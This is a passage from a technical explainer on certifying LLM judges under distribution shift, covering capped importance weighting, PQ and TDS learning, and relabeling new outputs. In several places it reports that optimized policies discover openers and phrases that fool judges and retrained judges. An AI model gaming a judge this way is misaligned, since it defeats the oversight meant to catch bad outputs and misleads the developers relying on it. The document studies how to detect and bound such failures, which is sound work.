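2. Weight each labeled output by how much likelier it is under the capped policy than under the policies that produced the labels.
3. Estimate the rate of undesirable events from the weighted labels, counting one additional output as an event with the largest possible weight.
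4. If the estimate is within the tolerance, raise the cap and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last cap that passed.
5. In deployment, draw an output from the optimized policy and keep it with probability c/w(x), or always if w(x) is below c. If the draw fails, try again.

The search runs from safe to aggressive policies because the event rate may not always rise with the cap. Choosing the most aggressive policy with an acceptable estimate would favor policies whose risk the sample happened to understate.

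In the example of short and long answers, the judge disagrees with humans on 14% of the optimized policy's outputs. A cap of 1 keeps every short answer and a third of the long explanations. Long explanations fall from 60% of the outputs to 33%, and the disagreement rate falls to exactly 10%. With 1,000 labels, the additional output in step 3 lowers the cap to about 0.96. The judge can now give a verdict on every output, but users get far fewer long explanations, whether or not they preferred them.

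The capped policy cannot produce outputs outside the safe policy's support, because min(q, c · p) is zero wherever p is zero. But if a search always ends in the same text, q is zero for all other texts, and rescaling gives that text a probability of 1 again, however low the cap. Prinster and colleagues therefore require the optimized policy to give positive probability to everything the safe policy can produce. A developer can meet this requirement by mixing in a small share of the safe policy's outputs.

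The theorem also assumes that the prompts do not change and that both policies' probabilities can be computed. It limits the average event rate to α plus a term for how unstable the cap is. If replacing one labeled output would change the cap by 5% on average, then at a tolerance α of 10% the limit is 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14.5%. The exact weights take too long to compute when the labels come from several rounds of optimization, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the past policies with a single mixture.

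The hardest test was a synthetic version of biological sequence design. A 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and only some sequences were feasible. After each round, the model learned from the scores of its own proposals. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. A cap kept that share near the chosen tolerance while the scores continued to improve.

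In some runs, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible proposals. Prinster and colleagues report this for tolerances above 60%, which would be useless for a judge. In another experiment, with a tolerance of 20%, a capped rule for choosing training data also kept violations within the limit, and sometimes produced a more accurate model than the uncapped rule. In both experiments, an automatic check could label every new output with almost no effort, an advantage that judges lack.

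### What the cap costs

A policy whose weights never exceed M earns the highest average reward by producing only the top 1/M of the safe policy's outputs. If rewards under the safe policy are normally distributed, this average is at most 2.0 standard deviations above the safe policy's average for M = 16, 2.7 for M = 100 and 3.4 for M = 1,000. The earlier example with a weak KL penalty reached 4.0, which requires a maximum weight of at least about 12,000.

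The cap also has to be strict before the old labels become useful again. The table shows the effect of several caps on the lognormal example with a divergence of 5 nats.

| Cap c | Draws kept | Largest weight after rescaling | Effective labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9 | 162 |
| 10 | 30% | 33 | 53 |
| 100 | 57% | 176 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 81% | about 1,200 | 3 |

To get even 162 effective labels, the developer has to discard 89% of the optimized policy's outputs. This takes about nine draws for each output kept and loses most of the optimization. A cap is therefore a good choice when the policy has moved only a little too far, or when the extreme outputs are mostly bad ones like the openers.

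### Abstaining where the labels leave the verdict open

Weighted conformal prediction abstains on an output when too few labels resemble it. PQ learning, which Goldwasser and co-authors introduced in 2020, instead abstains when the labels are compatible with more than one answer. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give the definition. The learner receives labeled examples from P and unlabeled examples from Q, and returns a classifier that may abstain. For any small η, two conditions must hold with high probability:

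- the classifier gives a wrong answer on at most a share η of the examples from Q;
- it abstains on at most a share η of the examples from P.

The second condition limits abstention on the old distribution P because no method can guarantee that it will answer often on the new distribution Q, which might lie entirely outside P's support. The abstention rate under Q is at most η plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This limit is 20% + η for a policy that replaces 20% of its outputs with new openers. For best-of-16, the distance is 78%, so the limit is loose, but the weights never exceed 16, so the abstention rate is also at most 16η. With η = 1%, the classifier abstains on at most 16% of the new outputs.

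PQ learning can achieve this because it assumes much more about the labels than covariate shift does. It assumes that one fixed function from a known class determines every label, on and off support. Suppose a developer knows that a judge agrees with humans on all responses longer than some cutoff and on none of the shorter ones, but doesn't know the cutoff. If the calibration responses have 100 to 300 tokens and the judge was right about all of them, the cutoff must be below 100. The developer can then trust the judge on a 1,000-token response, even though P never produces one. The judge must still abstain on a two-token response, because the cutoff could be higher than that.

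To find such cases, the original algorithm first fits a classifier to the labels. It then searches for other functions in the class that match the classifier on the old outputs but contradict it on many of the new ones, and abstains where they disagree. The classifier and each such function are, in effect, the two worlds of the earlier impossibility argument. The unlabeled outputs show which disagreements matter for the current policy.

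Kalai and Kanade's version needs an easier kind of search. It groups the outputs by the classifier's answer and trains models within each group to recognize outputs that clearly come from Q. It abstains on those while keeping nearly all the outputs that could have come from P.

No one knows a class of functions that contains the true pattern of a judge's errors. If the judge in the example also fails on responses longer than 500 tokens, the assumption of a single cutoff is wrong, and no one could detect this from the calibration data. Human verdicts are also noisy, so no function of the output predicts them perfectly.

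*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) studies a related approach, TDS learning, in which the learner accepts or rejects the new distribution as a whole. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on Q. If P and Q are the same, the learner must accept with high probability. One of the paper's algorithms compares the averages of features, and of products of features, in the new outputs with those under the old distribution. It rejects if any of them differ noticeably, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the old labels.

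Klivans and colleagues also allow for labels that no function in the class fits perfectly. Their bound depends on λ, the lowest combined error on P and Q that any function in the class achieves. The error after acceptance is at most a constant multiple of λ, plus a small term, and they proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. But λ depends on the human verdicts on the new outputs, so a developer without those verdicts cannot tell whether the bound is 2% or 50%.

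TDS learners also reject too readily for an optimized policy. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the earlier algorithms may reject after a shift much smaller than the error the developer is willing to accept. Their version must accept when the total variation distance is at most a constant multiple of that error. At a distance of 78%, as for best-of-16, it may always reject, and the developer would learn only that the policy has changed.

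Goel and colleagues also made PQ learning much faster for several simple classes, such as decision trees. Their algorithms require the old inputs to follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, and text features do not. For now, these results are less useful as tools for a developer than for showing which assumptions would permit a verdict on outputs outside the calibration support.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions. The learner sees an expert's actions in one environment, but in a second environment it sees only the situations that the expert's actions lead to. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small group of equally well-fitting policies would act differently. If the two environments have no situations in common, even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine what the expert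 would do in the second, and the learner has to stop. When the expert's choices are partly random, as human verdicts are, the number of labels must grow at least as fast as 1/η³, even for a single step.

### Labeling some of the new outputs

The most direct remedy is to ask people about the outputs the policy now produces. Suppose that a share ε of the calibration set comes from the new policy and the rest from the old distribution. The calibration distribution is then (1 − ε)P + εQ, and the weight of an output is

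w′(x) = q(x) / ((1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)) ≤ 1/ε.

The bound holds because the denominator is at least εq(x). An output that P never produces has a weight of exactly 1/ε, so everything the current policy writes is now within the support. With ε = 10%, the weight of the openers whose frequency rose from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5 falls from 4,000 to just under 10.

The bound also shows that a few new labels can prevent vacuous sets. Suppose m of the n labels are new. The largest possible weight is n/m and the labels' total weight averages n, so a new output has at most about 1/(m + 1) of the total weight, including its own. At a tolerance of 10%, nine new labels are enough on average, however large the old set is.

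The table shows what 100 new labels add to 900 old ones.

| Change in the policy | Largest weight before | Largest weight after | Effective labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers to long explanations | 3 | 2.5 | 585 |
| 20% new openers, the rest unchanged | infinite | 10 | 377 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 6.4 | 230 |
| Lognormal drift of 5 nats | unbounded | 10 | 128 |
| No outputs in common | infinite | 10 | 100 |

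The developer could instead use only the 100 new labels, which avoids having to estimate a ratio for the weights or assume that today's annotators would agree with last year's. In the first row, the old labels are worth keeping because they raise the effective number of labels from 100 to 585. With 5 nats of drift, they add only 28, which hardly justifies the risk of errors in the weights.

In the worst case, the old labels do not reduce the number of new labels the developer needs. Certifying a tolerance of 10% by rejection sampling takes at least 29 surviving draws, even for a perfect judge. With weights up to 1/ε, getting those draws takes 29/ε labels in total, of which 29 are new. The developer could have certified the judge with those 29 alone. A more realistic judge, with a true disagreement rate of 5%, needs about 100 new labels for a 50% chance of passing.

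These numbers are small compared with the number of labels needed to get the missing outputs from P. Finding five openers took about 100,000 labels on outputs from P, but takes about 25 on outputs from a policy that writes an opener every fifth time. If the developer has already fixed the confidence threshold, the judge can also run first, so that people need to label only the outputs on which it gives a verdict.

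The developer can reduce the number of labels further by labeling only the outputs that the old set lacks. In the example with 20% openers and 5% disagreement elsewhere, the judge meets a tolerance of 10% if it disagrees with humans on at most 30% of the openers. If the 5% is certain, nine labeled openers without a disagreement establish this at 95% confidence, because 0.7^9 is about 4%. A random sample of the new policy's outputs would need about 45 outputs to include nine openers. Labeling only the missing outputs requires the developer to recognize them, whereas a random sample can also include ones that nobody thought to look for.

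### After the next update

The bound of 1/ε applies only to the policy that supplied the new labels. Let Q₁ be that policy and Q₂ the policy after more training. The new weight is at most

(1/ε) · q₂(x)/q₁(x),

and the second factor can again be huge or infinite. If the developer applies best-of-16 to the newly labeled policy, the limit rises from 10 to 160. If training discovers a new phrase that fools the judge, the phrase may be as far off support as the openers were. This is a realistic worry, because in the experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, new searches kept finding phrases that fooled the retrained judges.

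Frequent relabeling keeps the second factor small. When the policy's average reward rises by 4 standard deviations, the divergence is 8 nats, and the effective sample size at the end is about one ten-millionth of the number of initial labels. If the developer instead collects new labels each time the reward has risen by 1 standard deviation, each stage has a divergence of only 0.5 nats, and the effective sample size at its end is still 37% of the number of labels collected at its start. With 1,000 labels per stage, the effective sample size is always at least about 370. This requires 4,000 labels for a training run that was supposed to need 1,000, and longer runs need proportionally more.

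The developer also has to keep these labels out of training. A judge trained on them may learn to reproduce them without getting better at judging other outputs, so its disagreement rate on these labels would be too low an estimate of its rate elsewhere. A policy trained on them may learn to avoid the specific failures that people marked and move toward others that nobody has labeled.

Reusing the labels to choose between judges creates a milder version of the problem. Suppose 20 versions of a judge each have a true disagreement rate of 10%, and the developer tests them all on the same 100 labels. At 95% confidence, the binomial test allows at most 4 disagreements, so each version has about a 2.4% chance of passing. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%.

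*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule for language models that choose among fixed options. Developers also use such models as cheap first judges. The method splits each labeled set in half. It uses the first half to train a model that predicts errors and to supply candidate thresholds, and the second half only to certify those thresholds. Each type of data with its own labels gets its own threshold. An input that resembles none of these types gets the stricter of two existing thresholds, without a guarantee.

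Their experiments with small models show why each new type of data needs its own labels. They used labels from the original tasks and two unrelated ones to certify thresholds for a 10% error rate, then applied those thresholds to tasks and option lists that had changed in various ways. Their best method exceeded the 10% rate in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, while conformal sets exceeded it in 9 to 14.
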